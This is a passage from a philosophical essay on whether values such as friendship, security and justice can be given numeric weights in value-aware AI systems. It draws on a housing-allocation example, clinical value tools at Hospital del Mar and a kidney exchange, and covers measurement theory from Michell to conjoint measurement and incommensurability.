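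It isn't obvious that a threat should change the weights. One could say that the family cares about security as much as before, and that a weak door provides less of it when someone is trying to get in. The program would then keep Town A's usual weights and lower flat P's level for security. It would choose flat Q once that level fell from 4 to below 1. Either method is defensible, but using both would count the threat twice. A town that sets conditional weights therefore needs to know which circumstances its staff have already allowed for in the levels.

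### Turning many people's weights into one set

So far, the towns' weights have been assumed. In the model, each person and each group can have a taxonomy of values, and a group's taxonomy need not match those of its members. Osman and d'Inverno leave how a group should agree on its taxonomy to future work. They expect the method to vary. A company might fix the values of a robot it sells, a hospital might elect a board of medical staff, and the users of an app might vote.

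For the arithmetic, they refer to a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022), *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, which looks for the group number that is closest to everyone's individual numbers. In the simplest case, with one weight to settle, it chooses the number s that minimises

sum over all members of |member's weight − s|^p

The exponent p determines what "closest" means. With p = 1, the method minimises total disagreement, which its designers associate with utilitarian ethics. As p grows, large disagreements count for more. In the limit, only the most dissatisfied member's disagreement counts, which is an egalitarian rule.

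Suppose Town A has three residents, whose weights for friendship are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. They agree to split the remaining weight between security and justice in the ratio 3 to 2.

| Rule | Town's weight for friendship | Flat chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total disagreement (p = 1) | 0.30 | Q |
| Smallest total of squared disagreements (p = 2) | 0.43 | P |
| Smallest disagreement for the worst-off resident (p → ∞) | 0.50 | P |

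The last rule gives the same weights that Town A has been using, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But two of the three residents would choose flat Q with their own weights, so a vote on the flats would have gone the other way. "The town's weights" depend partly on who chose p. The town could vote on p as well, but it would need a voting rule to do so.

More recent work allows a society to have more than one set of numbers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses people's preferences among options to learn both a shared way of grading how far each option promotes each value and a small number of value systems, each of which fits one group of people. A 2026 follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions over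 many steps. It defines a society's value system as the shared grading, a list of value systems, and a rule that assigns each member to one of them.

For a town divided between people who think like Town A and people who think like Town B, this is clearly better than an average that suits neither. The program could score flats for each family using its own group's weights. But if two families from different groups want the same flat, the list doesn't show which group's weights to use.

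The 2025 method was tried on travel choices, and the groups it found reflected the purpose of people's journeys, such as shopping or business, as well as their preferences. This matters for what the numbers mean. A woman who pays for the fast train on Monday and takes the slow one on Saturday may have the same values all week and a meeting on Monday. If the method puts business travellers in one group and shoppers in another, it may have found conditional weights and labelled them as the weights of two communities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* lists separating people's goals from their values as future work. It also concedes that the learned gradings are hard to interpret, and that a shared grading may not exist in a multicultural society. (Inferring weights from behaviour raises wider problems, and so does the question of whether a community can validate its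 own scale.)

### A hospital that ranks justice first and cannot define it

The most ambitious application of the model is at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital has a five-level scale of treatment intensity. Level 1 allows every measure that might prolong a patient's life, and level 5 provides only comfort care. Staff choose a level together with the patient or the patient's representatives. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, a page from the European project behind the work, describes the intended tool, which would give clinicians feedback on the actions they are considering. A doctor would enter the possible treatments, and the tool would show which values each one promotes or demotes.

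The main values are the standard four of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes) and justice (treating patients fairly). In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues report that several months of intensive discussion with three doctors in 2023 and 2024 produced equations for beneficence and non-maleficence. The program compares the patient's condition before and after a treatment on criteria such as frailty, pain and independence. The simplest version adds up the changes. Frailty and discomfort each have three levels, from low to high, so a one-level drop in frailty counts the same as a one-level drop in discomfort, although the levels are only ordinal.

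For autonomy, the doctors agreed on three rules: staff must inform the patient (unless the patient prefers not to know), respect the patient's wishes about treatment, and not pressure the patient to accept or refuse it. Each rule counts as 1 if staff followed it and 0 if they didn't. The doctors found no equation or set of rules for justice, partly because whether a treatment was just depends on how the hospital has treated similar patients, which a single patient's record can't show.

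Osman and d'Inverno report that the three doctors agreed to rank justice first among the four values, followed by non-maleficence, autonomy and beneficence. But justice is the only one of the four without a level, so in a weighted sum even a large weight for it would have nothing to multiply.

The ranking also causes trouble in practice. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes a case from a collection they are building. A 73-year-old with complex chronic disease was expected to live less than six months. A doctor inserted an abdominal catheter to make the patient more comfortable, though staff did not consider it useful. The doctors who recorded the case judged that this promoted autonomy and beneficence and demoted non-maleficence and justice. If each judgement counts as plus or minus one, every set of weights that respects the doctors'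 ranking gives the catheter a negative total, because both demoted values rank above both promoted ones. The catheter may still have been right, because the entry records only the direction of each effect, and a lot of comfort can outweigh a little harm. The entry also lists gains in pain control and quality of life, and a loss in cost efficiency, none of which appear in the ranking.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a study with ten doctors and nurses to replace the views of three doctors with a broader range. They planned to use 75 real cases to generate about 150 realistic ones in which values conflict. Each participant would predict how 15 patients would fare after a given treatment, then judge, for 45 other cases, whether the treatment promoted, demoted or did not affect each value. A search program would then look for the arithmetic formula that best fitted the answers, with a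 penalty for complicated formulas. This design has an advantage over months of discussion because clinicians find it easier to judge a case than to write an equation. It doesn't solve the problem with justice, since participants still see one patient at a time, but the team hoped that working on the cases would bring out some rules for it.

By 2025 the project had stopped ranking the values. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns how clinicians judge each value separately. It then discards any treatment if another does at least as well on every value and better on at least one, and leaves the doctor to choose among the rest. This fits the theory behind the four values, which sets no fixed order among them. But to write a protocol, somebody has to make one of the remaining treatments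 obligatory for each type of patient, and that requires weighing the values against each other. The paper claims that the resulting protocol is aligned with all four values by construction. This is too strong, because a treatment that does more for autonomy than any other stays on the list even if it harms the patient and is unfair to everybody else. The team had not yet analysed the algorithm's effect on the hospital's own protocols, so there is no evidence so far that it improves care.

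### Weights from the public in a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) derived weights from people's answers and used them to guide an algorithm's choices. In a kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is not a match can swap donors with another patient in the same position. Software searches for the best set of swaps, and often several sets would give the same number of patients a kidney.

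The researchers first asked people recruited online which features of a patient ought to count. They then described patients who differed in three ways: they were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a new group of participants chose who should get the kidney. The researchers estimated a weight for each profile with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into numbers, which assumes that

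probability of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

If three-quarters of the participants choose patient 1, for example, her weight is three times that of patient 2. Unlike Town A's weights, which each apply to one good, these apply to a whole patient. They also depend on how widely people agree. If 99 per cent of participants would give the kidney to the younger of two patients, her weight is 99 times the other's, even if they all found the choice close.

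The algorithm used the weights only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the set of swaps with the highest total weight among those that achieved that number. In simulations, patients with the profiles that participants favoured got kidneys more often than under an algorithm that ignored the profiles, and patients with the least favoured profiles got them less often. The exact weights made little difference as long as they kept the profiles in the same order.

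That is reassuring for anyone who doubts that such weights carry more than a ranking, but it depends heavily on where the weights entered the algorithm. If the researchers had maximised total weight, a patient with a weight of 1 would have counted for as much as ten patients with weights of 0.1, and the algorithm could have given up several transplants to secure hers. The people who supplied the weights were strangers recruited online who would not have to live with the result, so they weren't a community in Town A's sense.

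### Weights from one author or a panel of experts

Letting one person choose the numbers is much quicker. Sean Sweeney did this in his "ethics calculator", which he outlined on the forum LessWrong in 2023 as a way for a future AI system to weigh the benefits and harms of its actions. Decisional value scores, a proposal from research on AI ethics, apply to a system's past decisions. Assessors choose a standard, score each decision by whether it met the standard, and total or average the results. Both designs avoid having to combine many people's weights. But if a tenant in Town B disagrees with the numbers, the only answer is that Sweeney or the assessors thought otherwise. With a vote, the tenant would at least have had a say in choosing them.

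Experts also have a large say in community weights, so the contrast with them is less sharp than it looks. Osman and d'Inverno expect members to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to write the properties that define them, which is the step where the fraction was turned upside down. In the lecture slides *Machines that now what matters*, their colleague Sierra (2025) wants communities to control AI, but also has the human designer decide how a value is "grounded", or defined in checkable facts, and notes that this gives control over its meaning. For example, if a town sets the weight for security at 0.6 and an engineer defines security as the thickness of the front door, the town hasn't decided very much.

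Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, run into the same difficulty with city water policy. Their list of relevant values includes security and fairness, and they ask designers to turn each value into something measurable. Their example is sustainability, for which a city can set a target for average water use per person. Fairness doesn't come with a similar quantity to measure. For values that are hard to measure, they let a designer instead define a state of affairs that the system must always reach or avoid, which needs no weight. A household with no drinking water might be one such state.

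### The case for writing the weights down

The best argument for these proposals is that people can question and correct written weights, even if the numbers don't measure anything. Housing staff who allocate flats by judgement also trade friendship against security, but outsiders can't see the rate, which may vary between officials. Once Town A has written down 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a tenant can ask why one point of friendship is worth 1.7 points of security. She can point out that the weights would send a family under threat to the flat with the poor door, and the town can add a condition. The town can also recalculate past cases to see who would have received a different flat.

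uHelp provides a small example of such a revision. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app at first compares a member's requests with the number of times others have chosen her as a helper. Some members volunteer again and again but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community notices, and adds a rule that counts offers instead. A reader can find the upside-down fraction in the same way, because it is on the page. If a program had learned the same mistake from examples and stored it among millions of parameters, the members might have noticed only that the app seemed unfair.

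Explicit definitions also let people test rules before they adopt them. Sierra describes a simulated tax system in which some people cheat. A program adjusts the tax rates, the redistribution, the chance of catching cheats and the fines to promote either equality or fairness. Collecting taxes mattered most for equality, and dealing with cheats mattered most for fairness. Rules that promoted fairness also led to more equality, but not the other way round. These results hold only for the designers' definitions of equality and fairness, but anyone who prefers another definition can put it in and run the simulation again.

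The value of this openness depends on who can use it. A tenant can question a weight of 0.5 more easily than a formula for the difference between two distributions, and the uHelp formulas are simple. Sierra's model of good self-government is the irrigation communities of L'Horta, the farmland around Valencia, where 84 irrigators approved formal rules for sharing water in 1435. Members take water in turn and in proportion to their land. They elect officials, hold weekly meetings to settle disputes, and rarely have to punish anyone. This is strong evidence that communities can write, enforce and revise their own rules, but the irrigators share water, which they can measure, and their rules don't assign a weight to fairness. Noriega and Plaza list commensurability, followed by a question mark, among the topics that still need research.

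## Do the numbers measure anything?

The irrigators of L'Horta can check how much water a farmer has taken, and a farmer who disputes the figure can ask someone to measure the flow again. A tenant who disputes the 8 that flat P got for friendship has no such remedy. She can ask the housing staff to think again, but no instrument could prove them wrong. Critics of practical numbers think this is more than an inconvenience. They argue as follows:

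1. Measuring an attribute means finding out how many units of it something has, which is possible only if the attribute has a quantitative structure.
2. Nobody has shown that friendship or justice has a quantitative structure.
3. The numbers for friendship and justice therefore record a convention, not an amount.
4. So nobody can learn anything about friendship or justice by adding the numbers up.

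The argument is against pragmatic measurement, which assigns numbers by a convention chosen for its usefulness, without showing that the attribute has a quantitative structure. Town A's friendship scores are a clear example. The argument applies less well to security, because part of security is the risk of burglary or injury, and a risk is a probability with a true zero. The argument is also relevant to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Schmer-Galunder (2026) complains in *Culture in the Code* that people who debate alignment rarely examine the assumptions that values can be put into numbers and that the numbers capture what matters.

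The critics' argument moves too quickly from the claim that nobody has shown friendship to be a quantity to the claim that it isn't one. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, recalls that medieval followers of Aristotle said much the same about heat. They held that it was a quality, because putting two hot bodies together doesn't make a greater heat in the way that two lengths make a greater length. Physicists now treat temperature as a quantity, but it took them centuries to justify doing so. The critics have a stronger case if they claim only that Town A isn't yet justified in calling its scores measurements. To judge even that claim, we need to know what would show that friendship is a quantity.

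### Adding friendships together

*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) defines measurement as estimating the ratio between an amount of an attribute and a unit of the same attribute. For example, a rod is three metres long if it is three times as long as one metre. Such ratios exist only if the amounts are related in certain ways, which the mathematician Otto Hölder set out in 1901. In Michell's version, if two lengths differ, there must be a third length that makes up the difference. The order and grouping in which we add lengths must not change the total. There must be another length between any two different lengths, and no gaps in the series.

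The condition about differences is already hard for friendship to meet. If flat P offers more friendship than flat Q, it must do so by some amount, and that amount must be comparable in principle with others. The staff may be certain that P is better and still have no idea what such an amount would be. Michell stresses that logic doesn't guarantee that any attribute has this structure. The claim that friendship comes in amounts is an empirical hypothesis, and anyone who relies on it is responsible for testing it.

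In 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell described the most direct kind of test, which is to look for a physical operation that behaves like addition. We can lay two rods end to end, put two weights in the same pan of a balance or connect two resistors in series. If the order in which we combine them makes no difference and we can build up a scale from equal units, then adding the numbers corresponds to something we can do with the objects. As a member of the British Association committee that argued about loudness, Campbell objected that psychologists had only put sensations in order, which doesn't justify adding them.

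Nothing people do with friendships seems to pass Campbell's test. A tenant who would rate her friendships with two neighbours at 4 each doesn't thereby have a friendship of 8. She may have two people to chat to but nobody to ring at three in the morning. Justice is no easier to add up. Two slightly unfair allocations may make a worse injustice if the same household loses both times, but if a different household loses each time, the second may partly correct the first.

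But Campbell accepted that some quantities, such as density and temperature, have to be measured through others. Temperatures don't add when water is combined, so two cups at 40 °C make a jug at 40 °C, not 80 °C. A critic who insists on physical addition therefore asks too much. According to Larroulet Philippi, nobody now defends that requirement for all measurement, because it would rule out measuring temperature and the masses of the planets. A less direct method might work for friendship too.

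### A test that needs only a ranking

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method called conjoint measurement, which looks for quantitative structure in two attributes by studying their joint effect on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. The researcher only needs to judge which of two volumes is larger, without measuring either. If the ranking of volumes meets certain conditions, the researcher can construct scales for temperature and pressure whose values add. Luce (1965) explains that the construction relies on the trade-off between the two attributes rather than on joining objects together.

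This suits the housing case quite well, because a tenant can rank whole flats without measuring anything. Suppose a tenant ranks nine flats from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the flats differ only in their front doors and in how many of her friends live nearby.

| | No lock | Ordinary lock | Reinforced door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friends nearby | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| One friend nearby | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Several friends nearby | 4 | 8 | 9 |

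The ranking looks sensible. Whatever the door, she prefers more friends, and however many friends she has nearby, she prefers a better door. But no weighted sum can reproduce it. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the contributions to her score of no friends, one friend and several friends, with their weight included. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the same for no lock, an ordinary lock and a reinforced door. She prefers one friend and no lock (3) to no friends and an ordinary lock (2), so

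f₁ + s₀ > f₀ + s₁

She also prefers several friends and an ordinary lock (8) to one friend and a reinforced door (7), so

f₂ + s₁ > f₁ + s₂

If we add the two lines, f₁ and s₁ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

f₂ + s₀ > f₀ + s₂

By the sum, she should prefer a flat with several friends and no lock to one with no friends and a reinforced door. But she prefers the second flat, ranking it 5 and the first 4. Luce and Tukey's rule against such rankings is called double cancellation, after the two terms that drop out.

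The tenant hasn't made a mistake. Perhaps she doesn't dare invite people round when the door won't lock, so extra friends do her little good. The value of one good then depends on the level of the other, and assigning different numbers to the levels can't remove that dependence. Multiplying the two goods instead of adding them wouldn't help, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Luce and Narens (1983) make this point about physics, where products are usual but sums of logarithms would work equally well. More complicated formulas have their own tests. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a model of how well rats solve problems that adds the effects of hunger and the size of the food reward, then multiplies the total by the effect of earlier learning. A ranking that fails double cancellation therefore counts against a weighted sum, but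 other formulas remain possible.

If another tenant's ranking passed this test and met the few further conditions the theory requires, it would yield friendship and security scales with equal steps in a common unit. These would be interval scales, which are all a weighted sum requires. I know of no better evidence a town could offer for its numbers.

Even so, the tenant ranked the flats by how much she wanted them, so the scale would show how much having friends nearby contributes to her preferences, which is narrower than friendship. A neighbour might pass the same test with very different numbers. Someone who thinks no lock could make up for losing a friend could still rank all nine flats by friends first, using the door only to break ties. Her ranking would pass double cancellation but give no rate at which she would trade friends for security.

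### Does psychology assume what it should test?

Tests like these have existed since the 1960s, but Michell complains that psychologists have hardly used them. He separates the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of devising a procedure to measure it. He calls taking up the instrumental task without the scientific one "at best speculation and, at worst, a pretence at science".

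Michell blames Stevens's definition of measurement for making the omission respectable. If measurement is any assignment of numerals according to rules, then a questionnaire with a scoring rule measures something by definition, and the psychologist never has to ask whether the attribute is a quantity. In the psychology library of a large European university, he found 44 books that defined measurement. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's pattern, and none gave a definition resembling the one used in physics. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, adds that students of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs and analyses tests, don't usually learn measurement theory, so they lack the concepts needed to raise the question.

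Michell calls this a "thought disorder" of the discipline, which is needlessly insulting, but the criticism is hard to dismiss. The statistician Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, agrees that psychologists have conspicuously failed to take up the scientific problem. The criticism also applies to the systems in the previous section. At Hospital del Mar, the simplest formula for benefit to a patient treats a one-level drop in frailty as equal to a one-level drop in discomfort. The formula's designers chose this assumption for simplicity, and it is the sort that Michell wants someone to test.

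From 2009 onwards, Michell went further and argued that many human attributes probably aren't quantities at all. Larroulet Philippi explains the argument through Michell's main example, a scale of how independent elderly people are. The scale lists twelve abilities, from climbing stairs to bowel control, which people tend to lose in a fixed order. Someone who can do everything her neighbour can, and one thing more, is clearly more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe alone, and Michell sees no common substance, "independence", that one loss removes more of than the other. He concludes that levels of independence have an order but no distances between them.

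Friendship also seems to come in degrees. Suppose one neighbour says hello, another also takes in your parcels, and a third would also sit by your bed in hospital. Each is more of a friend than the one before, but it is far from clear that the difference between the first two has a size we could compare with the difference between the last two.

But the argument also casts doubt on whether these attributes can be ordered. Larroulet Philippi points out that people don't always lose their abilities in the same sequence. If one woman can climb stairs but can't dress herself, and another can dress herself but can't climb stairs, Michell's account doesn't settle which of them is more independent. Nor does it settle whether a neighbour who takes in parcels but never says hello is more of a friend than one who says hello but never takes in parcels. So if friendship is just a list of different things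 that friends do, it may not even support a ranking, in which case Michell's claim that such attributes are ordinal is too strong. Michell's opponents can avoid both conclusions by denying that friendship is just the list.

### Recoding Town A's flats

We can work out what Town A's sum must assume without settling what friendship is. The table shows what happens to the town's first result when staff change only how they record friendship.

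| Change to the friendship figures | Flat P | Flat Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: levels 8 and 4, weight 0.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | P |
| Q's level recoded from 4 to 7 | 6.2 | 6.8 | Q |
| Both levels halved to 4 and 2, weight still 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | Q |
| Both levels halved, weight doubled to 1 | 6.2 | 5.3 | P |

Recoding Q's 4 as a 7 also makes Q win, as recoding P's 8 as a 6 did, and it keeps the order because P still has 8. Whenever each of two flats is better than the other on at least one good, we can make either one win by recoding the scores without changing any ranking. An official who wanted the family to have flat Q could therefore choose numbers that favour it while correctly reporting which flat is better on each good.

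Halving the levels is a more innocent change, like recording the driver's fuel in a larger unit. The staff might decide that a scale from 0 to 5 is easier to use, but Q then wins until somebody doubles the weight. A weight therefore means nothing apart from the range it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 for friendship could describe a town that cares a great deal about friendship or one that hardly cares at all, depending on what 0 and 10 stand for. If 10 means living next door to all your closest friends and 0 means knowing nobody for miles around, 0.5 may be rather low. If the whole scale covers only the difference between three acquaintances and four, 0.5 is far too high.

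This causes trouble for any town that gets its weights by asking residents how important friendship is to them, because the question doesn't include a range. The town would do better to describe both ends of each scale and ask residents whether they would rather see friendship or security rise from 0 to 10. If the staff later redefined what a 10 was, they would have to ask again.

So far the critics have the stronger case. They are right that if the levels are only ordinal, we can't use the total to judge which flat is better. Defenders of practical numbers have several replies, but they disagree about which step of the argument to reject.

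### Numbers that partly define what they measure

*Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025) argues that psychometric methods produce only pragmatic quantifications, which can have predictive power but don't justify conclusions about what the scale is named after. On this view, the simplest defence of the numbers, that they work, is not enough. Statistical software processes relations among data, whatever the data stand for. It will average a column of 1s, 2s and 3s whether they record finger rings or code different hand gestures. For the result to be about rings or gestures, someone has to establish a traceable connection between them and the numbers, which statistics cannot do.

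In Town A, for example, the staff might find that families stay longer in flats with high friendship scores, and could then use the score to predict how long a family will stay. But the same pattern would appear if the staff tended to give high scores to flats in quiet streets and families stayed for the quiet. Anyone who claims that the score measures friendship, and is not just useful for prediction, has to rule out explanations like this.

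The statistician Hand (2004), in *Measurement Theory and Practice*, rejects the choice between discovering a quantity and inventing one. Length and weight are physical attributes that exist before anyone measures them, whereas the procedure for measuring price inflation or a psychological trait also defines the concept. Government statisticians choose which goods to price, how much each should count and how to combine them. A different basket would give a different inflation rate, and it would be odd to ask which rate existed before anyone chose. The index can still be used to adjust pensions. On this view, the critics are right that Town A's numbers record a convention, but wrong that this makes them uninformative.

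If Town A adopts the convention of scoring friendship by counting the family's friends within walking distance, anyone can check the level. But the total then measures friendship only as well as that count does. A family that wants to know whether it will be lonely in flat Q learns only how many of its friends would live within walking distance.

Hand's position is also safer in its moderate form than in an extreme one. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so length measured by ruler and length measured by timing a light pulse are strictly two concepts. This view is too permissive, because it implies that if Town A counts friends and Town B asks tenants how well connected they feel, the towns can't disagree about friendship and neither can be wrong about it. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright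 and Fuller (2016) also object, on practical grounds, that we often gain confidence in a measurement when different procedures give roughly the same result, and a definition tied to one procedure makes this support hard to get.

If the procedure only partly defines the attribute, people can use the rest of the attribute to criticise the procedure. The members of uHelp did so when they noticed that counting how often people were chosen as helpers was unfair to volunteers whom nobody picked. But the critics' original question, whether the attribute has amounts, still applies to the part that the procedure doesn't define. Hand's reply therefore justifies the column of figures better than the column's heading. Town A would avoid some of Uher's criticism if it changed the heading from "friendship" to "friends within walking distance".

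### Friendship as a hidden cause

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a more ambitious answer in 1955. They treated what a test measures as a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate to explain people's results. A construct gets its meaning from its supposed links with other things, and researchers validate the test by checking those links. Larroulet Philippi uses this idea against Michell. If independence is a hidden cause of what people can do, the abilities on the list are its symptoms, and symptoms can differ in kind even when their cause varies in amount. Likewise, a town could suppose that strong ties in a neighbourhood lead people to visit one another, take in parcels and sit at hospital bedsides.

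Assuming that something is a quantity doesn't make it one, and most validation is too weak to show whether it is. Suppose people with higher friendship scores turn out to be less lonely. This supports the order of the scores, but not the size of the gaps between them. If the staff recoded every 4 as a 7 and left the 8s alone, people with higher scores would still be less lonely. The finding therefore gives no reason to prefer either version of the scores, and Town A's choice between the flats depends on which version is right.

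Larroulet Philippi uses earthquakes as an example of how to do better. Scientists used to grade earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression scale combines symptoms. In 1935 Charles Richter postulated a single quantity behind one precise effect, the largest swing recorded by a particular type of seismometer. He knew that distance, rock and depth also affect the swing, so he corrected for distance and kept to earthquakes in Southern California, where he assumed the other factors were roughly constant. His theory then made testable predictions. Measurements from different places should yield the same magnitude for the same earthquake, and the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. Later attempts to use the scale elsewhere exposed problems, which led to better scales.

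A similar programme for neighbourhood ties would have to estimate them once from, say, visits and again from favours, after allowing for residents' age and health. If the gap between the first and second neighbourhoods is twice the gap between the second and third when estimated from visits, it should also be twice as large when estimated from favours. This prediction is about distances, so it would fail if the numbers were carelessly recoded. Success would also largely answer Uher, because it would connect the numbers to their supposed cause in a way other researchers could check.

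Some psychometricians believe the Rasch model already gives them a shortcut. In this model, a person's chance of passing a test item depends only on the difference between her ability and the item's difficulty. *Fundamental Measurement*, a note on a website devoted to the model, quotes a 1977 claim that if the data fit, the cancellation condition holds and the test gives an interval scale. Michell disputes this. Researchers have reported that data from his own example, the scale of independence in old age, fit the Rasch model, even though its steps range from climbing stairs to bowel control. Either independence is more like a quantity than it appears, or a good fit proves less than the model's supporters think.

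So construct validation could in principle prove the critics wrong, but the work still has to be done. Larroulet Philippi himself says that programmes like Richter's are exceptional in the human sciences, where researchers more often apply a ready-made method whatever the subject. He thinks optimism about measuring human attributes is reasonable only if somebody is doing the work. Town A isn't doing it, and a housing office can't realistically wait for researchers to learn how to measure friendship before it allocates its next flat.

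### Concepts with no sharp edges

Bradburn and colleagues doubt that every useful concept corresponds to a single quantity. They distinguish "pinpoint" concepts, such as age, from "Ballung" concepts, such as poverty, health and human welfare. Ballung is a German word for a congested urban area with no clear boundary. A Ballung concept combines many features, often with no core, and which features matter depends on what we want the concept for. Friendship and justice aren't among their examples but fit the description very well.

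For Bradburn and colleagues, measuring involves saying what belongs to the concept, choosing a form of representation and setting rules for applying it, and all three have to match. The representation need not be a number line. A systematic, well-grounded assignment of values can therefore count as measurement without units, which challenges the critics' starting point. But this does little to help Town A, because Bradburn and colleagues consider an interval or ratio scale inappropriate for a Ballung concept.

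Researchers handle broad concepts such as friendship in several ways. One is to narrow the concept until it is precise. Geneticists and epidemiologists each do this with race, but they end up with two different concepts under the same name, so findings about one don't carry over to the other. Another is to list the parts of a concept in a table, as hospital ratings can do with staffing, reputation and death rates. Researchers can also combine the parts into a single index, but this brings back the problem of how to weight them. If Town A's friendship level combines the number of friends nearby with how close they are, somebody has to decide how many acquaintances equal a confidant before anyone can compare friendship with security.

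A table usually gives only a partial ranking. If one country does better than another on every indicator of health, its population is healthier. For a group of European countries with mixed results, Bradburn and colleagues hold that there is no fact about which is healthiest, and they attribute this to the concept of health rather than the measure. The same could happen with the flats. If flat P is near everyone the family would have near flat Q, and others too, P is better for friendship. If P is near three people they chat with and Q is near the one friend who minds their children, there may be no right answer, in which case the staff who write 8 and 4 would be making one up.

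I find this the most convincing account of what friendship and justice are like. Its practical advice also holds up well against Uher's objection, because each entry in a table can refer to something definite, such as whether anyone within walking distance could look after the children. But a program that follows this advice no longer has the single friendship level that its sum requires.

### Between a ranking and equal steps

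A town that keeps the sum could argue that its staff know more than the ranking. They may be unsure whether P's lead in friendship is three points or five, but sure that it is more than a tenth of a point. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the usual division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse for such cases. He redefines the division by what researchers believe about the distances between values, which allows for scales in between. The teaching page *Measurement Scales* makes the same point about survey ratings, where the gap between 1 and 2 may not equal the gap between 5 and 6 but is unlikely to be many times larger.

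Many methodologists, following Stevens, forbid researchers to average ordinal scores. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, notes that scholars have disputed for nearly 80 years whether the type of scale should restrict statistics at all. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, rejects a blanket ban and works out when ordinal scores can support a comparison between groups. The answer can depend on the scores. If the residents of one building score 2, 4 and 6 for friendship and those of another score 3, 5 and 7, the second building has the higher average under every recoding that keeps the order. If two residents score 1 and 9 and two others score 4 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, but recoding the 9 as a 6 keeps the order and lowers the first pair's average to 3.5, below the second pair's.

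Uher would object that even this much trust in the scores may be unwarranted. She asks why anyone should suppose that "neither agree nor disagree", scored 3, reflects more of anything than "strongly disagree", scored 1, when the person who ticks it may have no opinion or find the question irrelevant. She is right about the midpoint. She is less persuasive when she suggests that "agree" and "disagree" are also just different categories, since most people who tick "agree" surely mean to express more agreement than those who tick "disagree".

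Partial knowledge is useful for Town A. With the town's weights and the other levels fixed, flat P wins if it leads by more than 2.2 points in friendship. Staff who can defend a lead of between three and five points don't need to settle on four, because P wins throughout that range. If they can only say the lead is between one and five, they shouldn't let the program choose.

But Larroulet Philippi's own discussion of Michell raises a problem for this reply. If friendship is ordinal in itself, there are no distances between degrees of friendship to be uncertain about, so "between three and five points" isn't a cautious estimate of one. The reply works only if we already reject Michell's conclusion, or if the points refer to something other than amounts of friendship.

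The numbers could refer to what the family would accept in exchange. Flat Q is three points better for security and one point better for justice, which adds 1.1 to its score. Friendship has a weight of 0.5, so P needs a lead of 2.2 points in friendship to match that. Asking whether P's lead is large enough therefore means asking whether being near these friends matters more than the better door and the slightly fairer allocation. The staff can ask the family, or the town, that question without assuming that friendship comes in amounts. They do have to assume that people can answer it, and that the answers will be consistent enough from one pair of flats to the next to fix a rate of exchange.

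## Can friendship, justice and security be traded against each other at a rate?

Measuring two goods does not by itself give a rate between them. A builder can measure a door's height in centimetres and its weight in kilograms, both on ratio scales, but it makes no sense to ask how many kilograms a centimetre is worth until someone says what the door is for. A town could likewise develop sound scales for friendship and security and still find no rate at which one makes up for the other. Values can also be incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common unit, even when the options are easy to rank. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that there may be no unit for the enjoyment of watching television or of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them.

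Two values can also lack a rate because one takes priority over the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher James Griffin described "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. The tenant who ranked flats by friends first treats friendship this way. Griffin also described a weaker pattern, in which the priority begins only once there is enough of the other good. Once the front door locks properly, for example, any gain in friendship might matter more than any further gain in security. A program can follow either rule, because both rank every pair of flats. If all levels are whole numbers from 0 to 10, it can put friends first with a weighted sum that gives friendship 11 times the weight of security. This no longer works if the staff award half-points.

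A more serious threat to the weighted sum comes from pairs of options that no ranking seems to fit.

### A slightly better flat

Suppose the mother of the family has visited flats P and Q and can't call either the better home. The staff then tell her about a small improvement to flat P, which is that one more friendly acquaintance has moved into the building. Call the improved flat P+. The small-improvement argument runs as follows:

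1. Flat P is neither better nor worse than flat Q as a home for this family.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than Q.
4. If P and Q were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than Q.
5. So P and Q are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

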